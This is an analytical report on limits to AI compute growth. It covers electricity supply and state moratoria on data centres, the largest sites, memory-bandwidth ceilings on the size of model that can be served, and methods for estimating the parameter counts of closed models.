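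Building next to an existing power station avoids new long-distance lines, but regulators can still limit how much power a data centre takes directly from the plant. In 2024 Amazon bought a data centre campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and planned to take power directly from it. Other utilities objected that Amazon would benefit from the grid without paying its share, and in November 2024 federal regulators refused to let the direct supply grow from 300 MW to 480 MW. Amazon and the plant's owner then signed a new contract for up to 1,920 MW, delivered over the grid.

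#### Using less at peak hours

The largest potential source of new capacity is flexible demand. If data centres agree to cut their electricity use when demand peaks, utilities can connect them with hardly any new equipment, because they don't have to build for those hours. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in February 2025 that the 22 largest US grid regions could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption, and 126 GW if they gave up 1%. Ostrovsky notes that 76 GW is close to what US data centres might need in 2030.

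Losing 0.25% of a year's energy is equivalent to 22 hours of complete shutdown, although the cuts would mostly be partial and spread over more hours. At $2 an hour each, Abilene's million H100-equivalents rent for about $2 million an hour, so 22 hours of lost work would cost $44 million, compared with about $17.5 billion for a year's delay in opening the site.

Such agreements remain rare despite these numbers. Ostrovsky observes that data centres would already be making them if it were easy. Cloud companies promise customers uninterrupted service, and most utilities' rules were written for users who always need full supply. The Duke calculation compared total supply with total demand in each region and left out bottlenecks on particular power lines, so the spare capacity may not be where developers want to build.

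In August 2025 Google agreed with two utilities, in Indiana and Tennessee, to reduce its AI work when electricity demand peaks. A Texas law of the same year lets the grid operator, ERCOT, order new users of 75 MW or more to cut their power use in an emergency. Training is easier to pause than a chatbot because the training software regularly saves its progress and can resume from the last save.

#### Data centres in orbit

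Google and SpaceX have proposed putting AI chips on satellites, where sunlight is nearly constant and there is no queue for a grid connection. Google planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027, and SpaceX asked US regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites.

Chips are harder to cool in space than on the ground because in a vacuum they can lose heat only by radiation. A panel at 60°C that radiates from both faces sheds about 1.25 kilowatts per square metre. A gigawatt of chips would therefore need about 0.8 square kilometres of radiators, plus about 3 square kilometres of solar panels. Google estimated that orbital power would become competitive only if launch costs fell to around $200 per kilogram, which it thought possible by the mid-2030s. Orbital data centres are unlikely to ease any shortage this decade.

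### The largest sites

Despite these obstacles, the biggest sites have grown quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. The trend is based on only ten observations, and some sites account for more than one of them. When Epoch varied the data to reflect errors in its estimates of capacity and dates, the growth rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year.

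Power capacity has grown more slowly than computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record power capacity for computing equipment at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3x a year. The annual growth factor for computing capacity is about 1.4 times that for power, which matches the 40% a year improvement in chip efficiency. Both grew more slowly before 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months and their power doubled about every 13.

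| Site | Users | H100-equivalents | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1.1 million | August 2026 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 1.0 million | October 2026, projected |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 0.82 million | June 2026, projected |
| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | about 0.75 million | September 2026, six of eight buildings |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | OpenAI, Microsoft | 0.74 million | June 2026, projected |

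Epoch AI made the projections in June, and such dates can slip by several months. The Abilene figure assumes all six buildings Huxiu reports as delivered are full of chips. In November, Epoch's *AI data centers* still described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre. New Carlisle has more power, at 1,037 MW against Colossus 2's 946 MW, but its Amazon chips do less computation per watt.

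Epoch does not expect any site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Google's Goodnight campus in Texas could then reach 2 million H100-equivalents. Within months of that, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa could reach 3.5 million and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana 3.7 million. Extending the seven-month trend to January 2028 gives about 5 million, so even Hyperion would be somewhat below the trend, though within Epoch's margin of error.

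A training run may use only part of a site, because much of the hardware may be serving users.

### Permission to build

In November 2025 Texas governor Greg Abbott said he wanted the state to be an "epicenter of AI development". By the following summer he was campaigning for re-election amid local anger about data centres, and he changed course. Cobler (2026) describes the steps in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*. In June Abbott told ERCOT and the state's utility regulator to make data centres pay the full cost of the grid equipment they need. On 3 August he ordered ERCOT to stop connecting new data centres until it had audited them. On 21 September he extended the pause to permits from the state's environmental agency.

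A developer refused a grid connection might have turned to gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis, but the environmental order closed off that option because turbines need air permits. The second order also depends on a separate audit by the state's water planning agency.

The pause applies to new approvals, so sites already under construction can continue. *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (KERA News, 2026) reported that about 300 large data centres could face delays and that the order did not cover many others. ERCOT's audit includes sites beyond those 300 (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). ERCOT is asking about electricity and water use, ownership, tax breaks and effects on local communities, and is checking which projects are ready to build (Weber, 2026, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*). That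 check could speed up the queue later by removing speculative requests.

The energy research company BloombergNEF estimated that the pause put 20% of the US data centre pipeline at risk of delay (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). The delay could affect 49.8 GW of load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Together, the 20% and 49.8 GW figures imply a national pipeline of about 250 GW, several times what all US data centres use now. Many of those projects would never have opened anyway, so the capacity lost to the pause is probably well below 49.8 GW.

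ERCOT said in August that it aimed to finish the audit by December, and The Dallas Focal's *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026) reported on 7 December that it would come out that week. The pause may continue after the release. Abbott lost the November election, and Huxiu reports that his successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to hold all new approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents. The legislative session runs until the end of May 2027.

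#### Other states and counties

Two other governors-elect made similar promises, according to Huxiu. Keisha Lance Bottoms of Georgia plans to halt new data centre construction across the state by executive order. Amy Acton of Ohio favours a conditional pause that would require new data centres to pay all their electricity costs and be built only on old industrial land. The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centres in the world, voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a national moratorium, which has little chance of passing.

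Estimates of how much capacity these pauses threaten vary widely. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counts 158.6 GW of planned capacity, about 41% of the national total, in states whose incoming governors have promised pauses. Texas accounts for 88.4 GW of that. Orennia, an energy analytics company, puts the capacity newly at risk after the midterms at 191 GW, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). BloombergNEF's lower figure for Texas dates from before the election and covers only Abbott's pause. These figures are not forecasts of cancellations, because a promised pause may turn into a short review or a set of conditions that most large developers can meet.

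Household bills are one reason for the opposition, though evidence that data centres raise them is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in which states where demand grew tended to have lower average prices, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid. More recently, an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest to data centres. Raman (2026) also objects, in *Half of US data center pipeline is stalled*, that utilities are already charging customers for power plants and lines to serve data centres that may never open.

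Cancellations are harder to measure. Huxiu reports that at least 21 large US projects were cancelled between July and 4 November 2026, close to the 23 cancelled in all of 2025. It credits the count to Tokenpost, a cryptocurrency news site that is unlikely to be the original source. Huxiu also reports 69 cancellations since 2024, 33 of them mainly due to local opposition. Other projects presumably failed for reasons such as lack of money or tenants, so moratoria cannot explain all of the rise.

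Anthropic listed moratoria among the risks in the prospectus for its share offering, filed on 26 October. According to Huxiu, the company warned investors that some jurisdictions had approved or were considering pauses that could delay or block facilities it depends on, and that opponents were becoming better organised across jurisdictions. Prospectuses list almost any risk that could later lead to a lawsuit, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic expects to lose a particular site.

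### Higher costs or real delay

In December 2025 Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, because electricity costs little compared with chips. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for an H100-equivalent drawing 1.2 kilowatts, as at Abilene, costs about $840 a year. The hardware and building at Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, or $6,400 a year over five years. Electricity is therefore around 12% of the total, and doubling its price would raise the total by about 12%.

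Delay costs much more, because each month that finished hardware sits idle wastes about $530 of its value, assuming a five-year life. A developer therefore loses less by paying double for electricity for a year than by waiting seven weeks for a cheaper supply. That explains why xAI was willing to run on mobile turbines. It also suggests that companies that can afford the chips will usually find a way to power them, as Ostrovsky argues.

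Others see a more serious problem. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a severe near-term electricity shortage. In July 2025 Anthropic estimated that the US AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and said the country's energy system was not equipped for such rapid growth. Anthropic was lobbying for faster permits at the time, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described a similar problem that November, saying his company had chips in stock that it could not plug in. A Bloomberg analysis found that up to half of planned US data centres were at risk of delay or cancellation, though Raman's title describes them as "stalled".

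Much of the disagreement is about scale. One company can bypass the grid connection queue with a few hundred megawatts of turbines, but there are not enough turbines for every company to do so. Adding 40 GW a year would be equivalent to building about 140 sites a year, each the size of Colossus 1 in mid-2025. High prices encourage manufacturers to expand, but a new turbine factory takes years to build, and paying more does not get developers the type of air permit that Texas has stopped issuing.

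So far the evidence favours Epoch's view for the industry as a whole. If electricity had been the tightest limit in 2026, unused chips would have piled up and buyers would have stopped competing for more. Instead, memory makers sold out, and Anthropic agreed to pay a large premium for chips that were already running. Individual companies have still lost months to grid delays, and part of Anthropic's premium probably paid for the electricity supply that came with the chips.

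The balance could change around 2028. Huxiu collected estimates of US data centre capacity under construction, which range from 57 to 90 GW. If chip sales keep growing 2.5x a year and efficiency improves 1.4x a year, the power needed for each year's new chips will grow about 1.8x a year, from 40 GW in 2026 to about 70 GW in 2027 and 130 GW in 2028. Half of that would be needed in the United States if the country keeps its present share. The sites under construction would then cover the power needed for new US chips in 2027 and between a third and four fifths of that needed in 2028, or less if some of the sites are for ordinary cloud computing.

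If every US project not yet under construction stayed frozen after that, new chips could only replace old ones in existing buildings. Huxiu estimates that better efficiency would still double physical computing capacity each year. That looks too high, because it divides growth in training compute by growth in power, which counts longer training runs as efficiency gains. Epoch AI measured efficiency improving 1.4x a year, a rate at which capacity on a fixed power supply would take about two years to double. Developers would then have a strong reason to build abroad. Epoch AI already expects OpenAI's Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates to reach 2 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028.

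## Memory and the size of models that can be served

A developer with enough chips and electricity can train a model that is too large to serve at a useful speed. In the earlier worked example, 100,000 H100s could train a sparse model with 7.3 trillion parameters in 90 days. Servers built from the same chips would run it at about six tokens per second for each user, slower than people read. Memory causes this limit, which is one explanation for why leading models shrank after GPT-4 and grew again from late 2025.

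### Reading the model for every token

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together because they are known in advance, but it has to write its answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips read from HBM the parameters that the token uses and the KV cache, the stored record of the conversation so far. The arithmetic takes little time by comparison, so writing speed depends mostly on how fast the chips can read their memory.

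*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives memory bandwidth divided by the size of the parameters as an upper limit on how fast a dense model can generate tokens for a single user. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes per second, so it cannot generate more than about 47 tokens per second with this model, however fast its arithmetic is.

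Serving one user at a time would waste most of a chip's computing capacity. Providers run many conversations together in a batch, so that the chips read each parameter once and use it for all of them. Reiner Pope, who heads the chip start-up MatX and previously worked on Google's TPUs, said in an April 2026 lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast that serving without batches can cost a thousand times more per token. He estimates that an efficient batch has about 300 conversations multiplied by the model's sparsity, or 2,400 at 8x sparsity.

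Batching changes what the chips have to read. One token in a sparse model needs only the active parameters, but 2,400 tokens between them need nearly all the experts, the blocks that a sparse model chooses among. The chips therefore read the whole model on each pass, where a pass is one run through the model that moves every conversation in the batch forward. Each conversation also has its own KV cache, which no other user can share:

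time per pass ≥ (all parameters + KV caches of the whole batch) ÷ memory bandwidth

The caches can be as large as the model. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, puts Llama 3.1 405B's cache at 516 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 52 gigabytes. At 8 bits per parameter, the model fills 405 of the 640 gigabytes in an H100 server, which leaves room for only four such conversations. DeepSeek compressed the cache of its V3 model to 70 kilobytes per token.

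Dividing a chip's memory capacity by its memory bandwidth gives the time it takes to read all of its memory once. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* puts this at 24 milliseconds (ms) for an H100. Pope uses 20 ms as a rule of thumb across several generations of memory. Providers have little reason to make a pass much longer than that on one system, because the chips can read everything they hold in that time.

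### Why 72 chips are better than eight

A large model has to be spread over many chips. Developers usually put different experts on different chips, so at each layer a token's data travels to the chips that hold its experts and back. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so each pass requires more than a hundred of these transfers.

This works best within a scale-up system, a group of chips with links so fast that they can work almost as one machine. For H100s, this is a server of eight chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 newer chips in one rack. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others in the rack. Its connection outside the rack is 18 times slower, at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second.

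All the chips in a scale-up system read their share of the model at the same time, so their bandwidths add up. If the model does not fit in one system, the provider can use a pipeline, with the early layers in one rack and the later layers in the next. This needs only one handover between racks, but each token has to pass through them in turn, so the second rack adds memory without making it faster to read the model. Pope says that pipelines solve the capacity problem and larger scale-up systems help with bandwidth.

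The 7.3-trillion-parameter model takes up 3.65 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter. H100 servers in a pipeline read it at the speed of one server, about 26 terabytes per second, so each full read takes 138 ms. A GB200 rack reads 576 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia, and takes just over 6 ms.

Engineers take care to keep experts inside the fast group. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a guide to Nvidia's training software, advises developers to do this and to use pipelines for anything larger. When Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, the scheduling software had no information about which chips shared a rack and could split a group of experts between racks without warning. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how the engineers made the software detect each chip's rack and keep the groups together.

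Whether spreading experts across more chips in a rack helps depends on the batch size. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) measured the expert layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 8 and 64 chips of one rack. With 128 tokens per chip, the time per layer fell from 182 to 103 microseconds, because each chip held six experts instead of 48. With one token per chip there was no such gain, since each chip used only a few experts anyway. Very large batches did not gain either, because the arithmetic took longer than reading the experts' weights from memory.

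### Calculating a ceiling

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, used these relationships to derive a limit on model size in 2026. He considers a chain of N identical scale-up systems. In each system, half the memory holds parameters and half holds KV caches, and reading all the memory takes T milliseconds.

Each system spends T/2 reading its parameters, so the whole chain spends N × T/2. The caches take less time. To keep every system busy, the provider divides the conversations into N groups, and each group is at a different system at any moment. A system reads only one group's caches at a time, which takes T/2N. Over the whole chain, that adds up to T/2:

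time per pass = (N × T/2) + T/2 = (N + 1) × T/2

Nesov aims for 80 tokens per second for each user. He assumes that speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and checks them in one pass, yields three tokens per pass. A pass can then take up to 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 ms. Putting that into the formula gives the longest chain that is fast enough:

N + 1 ≤ 75 ÷ T

For an H100 server, 75 divided by 24 is 3.1, so the chain can have two servers. Nesov uses 20 ms for the H100 instead of Epoch's 24 ms, but the answer is the same.

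He also assumes 4-bit parameters, which take half a byte each. With half the memory reserved for them, each terabyte of memory in the chain can hold a trillion parameters.

| Scale-up system | Memory | Time to read it all | Longest chain | Ceiling on total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server, 8 chips | 0.64 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server, 8 chips | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
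| GB200 rack, 72 chips | 13.4 TB | 23 ms | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack, 72 chips | 20 TB | 35 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |

Newer systems with more memory have lower limits on model size. The GB300 rack has 50% more memory than the GB200 but the same bandwidth, so reading all of it takes longer and leaves too little of the allowed time to read a second rack. A provider that accepted 57 tokens per second could still chain two GB300 racks and serve a model with 40 trillion parameters.

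The same formula gives the six tokens per second for the 7.3-trillion-parameter model. The model just fits in half the memory of twelve H100 servers. Without speculative decoding, each token takes one pass through all twelve, which is 13 × 12 = 156 ms.

#### How much depends on the assumptions

The memory sizes and read times follow from hardware specifications. Nesov chose the target speed, the three tokens per pass, the 4-bit parameters and the even split of memory.

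Three tokens per pass looks optimistic. Epoch AI found that speculative decoding can as much as double speed in practice, and DeepSeek measured a gain of 1.8x for V3. It is also unclear how many developers served their largest models in 4 bits in 2023 and 2024, when the H100 had no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic. Each of these changes halves the ceiling:

| Assumptions | H100 servers | GB200 racks |
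|---|---|---|
| Nesov's | 1.3 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Two tokens per pass | 0.64 trillion | 13 trillion |
| 8-bit parameters | 0.64 trillion | 13 trillion |
| Two tokens per pass and 8-bit parameters | 0.32 trillion | 6.7 trillion |
| Nesov's, but 40 tokens per second | 3.2 trillion | 67 trillion |

The roughly twentyfold gap between the two kinds of hardware is much more reliable than any one number in the table, because it remains after every change.

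The target speed is partly a commercial choice. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, mentions coding tools with a fast mode that offers 2.5 times the speed at six times the price, so some users will pay a lot to avoid waiting. A provider whose customers accept slower responses could serve a much larger model on the same machines.

Real systems would also run slower than calculated. Nesov's calculation leaves out any arithmetic and network time that the chips cannot overlap with reading memory, and he suggests that a limit of 80 tokens per second might mean 60 in practice. Pope guesses that a handover between racks takes a few milliseconds, but says he could be off by a factor of ten.

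### What the training budget would have paid for

Nesov compares the ceiling with the model that developers could have trained each year. He estimates how many chips a leading developer could use for one pretraining run, assuming the same run length and utilisation as in the earlier worked example. His estimates are 32,000 H100s for 2024, 100,000 H100s for 2025, and either 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips for 2026.

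At 8x sparsity he uses 120 training tokens per active parameter, so the factor-of-six rule becomes

training compute = 6 × 120 × (active parameters)²

| Year | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1e25 | 170 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | 2e26 | 530 billion | 4.2 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 6e26 | 900 billion | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion |
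| 2026 | 1.3e27 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20–27 trillion |

In 2024, the compute-optimal model would have been three times too large to serve at the target speed. Seven H100 servers could have held it, but they would have served it at no more than about 31 tokens per second. By 2026, the compute-optimal model fits in a single GB200 rack, where it takes up 5 of the rack's 13.4 terabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter.

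The 2024 row describes what the hardware could have done, and no known model from that year used as much compute. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest 2024 model with a reliable compute figure, used 3.8e25 FLOP. A sparse model trained with that much compute would have had about 1.8 trillion parameters, only slightly above the ceiling. The 2026 row is closer to a known model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra used 9.4e26 FLOP, which implies about 9 trillion parameters if OpenAI spent all of it on pretraining and followed the same recipe. Nobody outside the company can confirm those assumptions.

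The date in the 2025 row is early for some developers. Nesov assumes a new system becomes available in large numbers about a year after its release, but in October 2025 most of OpenAI's capacity was probably still in eight-chip servers.

The ceiling matters because extra total parameters improve a sparse model and cost little to serve as long as they fit. They add no arithmetic, and a large batch shares each read of them from memory among thousands of users. Nesov therefore expects developers to increase the total until serving starts to get difficult. Pope similarly says that the cost of compute limits active parameters and the size of the scale-up system limits the total.

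### DeepSeek's way around it

Nesov's calculation requires each group of experts to stay within one scale-up system, but DeepSeek spread the experts of its V3 model across many servers. V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the smallest unit for generating answers as 320 Nvidia H800 chips in 40 ordinary eight-chip servers, with one expert of each layer on each chip. Data travelled between the servers over InfiniBand, the slower network that the guide to Megatron Core tells developers to avoid for this purpose.

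Those 320 chips had 25.6 terabytes of memory, almost as much as two GB200 racks, and could all read from it at once. If every model could run this way, the limit of 1.3 trillion parameters would no longer apply. DeepSeek later used a smaller unit of 144 chips, each of which generated an average of 1,850 tokens per second across all its users, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

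The network imposes a speed limit of its own, which DeepSeek calculated in its later paper. Suppose each chip handles 32 tokens at a time. At every layer, each token goes to nine experts as about 7,000 numbers, with one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. That is 6 megabytes, which takes 121 microseconds at 50 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek has two half-batches take turns, one computing while the other communicates, so each layer takes twice that:

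2 × 121 microseconds × 61 layers = 14.8 ms per pass

This allows at most 67 tokens per second, or about 120 with the measured gain from speculative decoding, so the network did not rule out Nesov's target of 80 tokens per second for this model. At the link speed of a GB200 rack, the same calculation gives 0.82 ms per pass and about 1,200 tokens per second. DeepSeek describes the latter figure as purely theoretical, and both results leave out delays that would slow a real system.

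Nesov accepts that the ceiling is not absolute, but he doubts that DeepSeek's method can work for the largest models without making them slow or expensive. Network delays occur twice in every layer, and larger models tend to have more layers.

DeepSeek's formula gives Nesov some support. A model with twice as many layers as DeepSeek's, each twice as wide, would have about eight times the active parameters, or 300 billion. It would send four times as much data per pass, which would take 59 ms. With a 1.8x speedup from speculative decoding, it would generate about 30 tokens per second, and even Nesov's 3x speedup would bring it only to 51. It would still have fewer active parameters than the 530 billion he calculates for 2024. The provider could speed it up by handling fewer tokens at a time, but fewer users would then share the cost of each pass.

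Every message between chips has a fixed delay that remains even when less data is sent. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) argues that this delay matters more than bandwidth when a model is generating text, and that it grows in larger systems because data has to pass through more switches. Epoch AI estimates that one common type of exchange between chips in an H100 server takes at least 30 microseconds, even for a single byte. Two of these exchanges per layer would add almost 4 ms to each pass through a 61-layer model.

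Developers can overcome much of the memory limit by spending more. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated for Epoch AI that the hardware of the time could probably serve a model with 100 trillion parameters at 10 to 20 tokens per second. Serving it would have cost about $3,000 per million output tokens, when OpenAI charged $10 for GPT-4o. In practice, a model is therefore too large to serve when it becomes too slow or too expensive for most customers.

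### Why models shrank after GPT-4

Until 2023, each generation of leading models was much larger than the last. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, GPT-3 had 175 billion and GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion. On that trend, models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024, but Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

Erdil estimated the models' sizes from their speeds and prices, because neither company published the sizes. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second, against at most 55 for GPT-4 Turbo, and charged a third as much. Erdil used a model of serving costs to find what size of GPT-4 could run that fast at that price, assuming H200s cost $3 an hour. He warned that the figure for GPT-4o could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the one for Claude is based on even weaker evidence.

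His explanation gives four reasons and does not mention the memory of scale-up systems. ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought in far more users than developers had expected, which made it worth training smaller models on more text, or training them to imitate larger ones. Under the compute-optimal ratio that DeepMind found in 2022, models were also smaller than earlier research had recommended. Reasoning models write many tokens before they answer, so speed became more valuable. Developers could also use extra compute to generate better training data instead of training a larger model.

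The publication Transformer gave another explanation in 2025, that developers had too few chips for much larger pretraining runs. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of that year. In the meantime, developers could improve models with less compute by training them to reason.

Memory cannot explain the whole decline. If GPT-4o had 200 billion parameters, it had less than a sixth of the 1.3 trillion that two H100 servers could handle, and was below even the strictest limit in the table of assumptions. OpenAI evidently chose a model much smaller than the largest it could serve because it wanted one that was cheap and fast.

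Memory better explains why nobody offered a much larger model alongside the small ones. By the formula, a 1.8-trillion-parameter model running on three H100 servers would generate 42 to 62 tokens per second, depending on whether each pass yields two or three tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at close to that speed, though OpenAI never disclosed its size. A model several times larger would have been slower, just as customers were beginning to pay for speed.

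A model that writes slowly is also hard to improve with reinforcement learning, because it has to write out every attempt. Developers without large scale-up systems therefore had a second reason to concentrate on small models.

Google has had large scale-up systems for years, so if memory was holding other companies back, Google could have trained and served larger models before them. Patel suggested to Pope that this was why Gemini had seemed ahead in pretraining. Pope, who had left Google by then, was not sure, because greater sparsity, a better design or better training data could also explain it. Without published sizes for Gemini, we can't tell from Google's case whether memory was the constraint.

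### Larger systems, larger models

By late 2025 several kinds of hardware could hold a model with trillions of parameters. *musings on reported cost of compute oct 2025* (2025) lists 6 terabytes of memory for each of Anthropic's Trainium2 racks, 0.64 to 1.44 for Nvidia's eight-chip servers, and 49 for a group of 256 of Google's TPU v7 chips, which Anthropic was expected to receive in 2026. If half the memory holds 4-bit parameters, as before, one Trainium2 rack has room for 6 trillion parameters and one TPU group for 49 trillion.

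Anthropic and Google could therefore serve larger models to all their users before OpenAI. Nvidia announced the GB200 rack in March 2024, but factories and data centre builders needed about two years to deliver enough racks to replace a large company's older servers. In late 2025 Nesov expected OpenAI to reach that point in the middle or second half of 2026. The first racks arrived much earlier, so OpenAI could train a large model with reinforcement learning, or sell a slow and expensive version, before it could offer one to all its users.

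Supply has since caught up. The bank Nomura expects Nvidia to deliver about 60,000 of its 72-chip racks (4.3 million chips) in 2026 and 75,000 racks in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). HBM is still scarce across the industry, but with racks this large, the shortage limits how many users a company can serve much more than it limits the size of its best model.

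Patel said in April 2026 that models much larger than GPT-4 had appeared only in the previous six months. That timing fits the memory explanation, since the models appeared after the machines that could run them. It fits Transformer's explanation almost as well, because the same new hardware also eased the shortage of chips for training. The two effects are hard to separate with so few models and no official sizes.

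The next large increase in the memory of Nvidia's systems, the Kyber rack, may be late. James (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* that SemiAnalysis blames a circuit board that connects the parts of the rack. Nvidia denied any change to its plans, according to Li (2026) in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*. Kyber would have more than 100 terabytes of memory, so a delay would mainly affect companies that want to serve models with tens of trillions of parameters and have no access to Google's TPUs.

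## How large today's closed models are

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts. Large racks made bigger models practical to serve, but outsiders can only infer whether the companies' best models have grown to match. There are three main ways to estimate a closed model's size: from its price and speed, from its recall of obscure facts, and from how well it has memorised famous texts. A few models of known size offer a check on all three methods.

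### Models of known size

Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, and the largest of 2026 come from Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, a sparsity of 27x. Moonshot released the weights in July, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives the same size for K3's successor. At 4 bits per parameter, either model needs 1.4 terabytes, which is too much for an eight-chip H200 server but only a tenth of the memory in a GB200 rack.

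Elon Musk is the main executive to have stated sizes for closed models. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese article on the delayed Grok 5, reports that in November 2025 he said the model would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the base of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which implies 3 trillion for the two older models. In April 2026 he said that models of 6 and 10 trillion parameters were in training at Colossus 2, without saying which would become Grok 5. Neither had been released as Grok 5 by 7 December.

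In July 2026, xAI's successor released a smaller model, Grok 4.5. Musk said its base has 1.5 trillion parameters, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. Nobody outside the company can check any of these numbers, but they are first-hand.

### Working back from price and speed

Analysts can estimate a closed model's size from the price and speed that customers see, as Erdil did for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

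The weakest assumption is the profit margin. In December 2024, Anthropic served Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens. Erdil thought that a very well-optimised provider might have broken even at that price and speed with the original GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. The estimate for Sonnet was less than a quarter of that, at 400 billion, largely because Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged well above cost.

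Batching also makes it harder to estimate a model's size from its speed or price, because it lets a provider sell the same model at different speeds and prices, as with the fast mode that SemiAnalysis describes for Anthropic's Opus. Precision adds further uncertainty, because halving the bits per parameter lets a model with twice as many parameters run at about the same speed.

Sparsity makes a model's total parameter count especially hard to estimate, because the amount of arithmetic depends on active parameters. An analyst who correctly estimated Kimi K3's active parameters at 104 billion, and then assumed 8x sparsity, would put the total at 830 billion instead of 2.8 trillion.

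Ignoring these complications can make size estimates unreliable. In July 2026, Grok 4.5 cost $6 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $50 for Claude Mythos 5, according to the investment data firm PitchBook (2026). If price were proportional to size, Musk's figure of 1.5 trillion parameters for Grok would imply 6 trillion for Opus and 12.5 trillion for Mythos. But SpaceXAI may have accepted a lower margin to win customers. Premoli, Foa and Bertolotti argue that API prices can give reliable parameter counts, but this is hard to reconcile with one Opus model selling at two prices, one six times the other.

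Alan Thompson, who maintains a popular table of model sizes, warns that an entry of 2 trillion parameters means roughly 1 to 3 trillion. Such estimates can also look better confirmed than they are. Thompson cites Erdil's estimate of 200 billion as a match for his own estimate of OpenAI's o1, but Erdil was estimating GPT-4o.

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates model size without using prices. The method estimates the width of a model's layers from the probabilities that a provider reports with each token, then uses the delay before the first token to estimate the number of layers and the total size. On open models above 3 billion parameters, the size estimates were off by 53% on average. That would be good accuracy for a closed model, but the method needs more than 200 billion tokens per model, which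 would probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at commercial prices.

### Counting the facts a model knows

Experiments suggest that language models store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model can often solve a maths problem by reasoning, but it cannot deduce the year an obscure museum opened. The number of such facts it can recall should therefore depend on its size.

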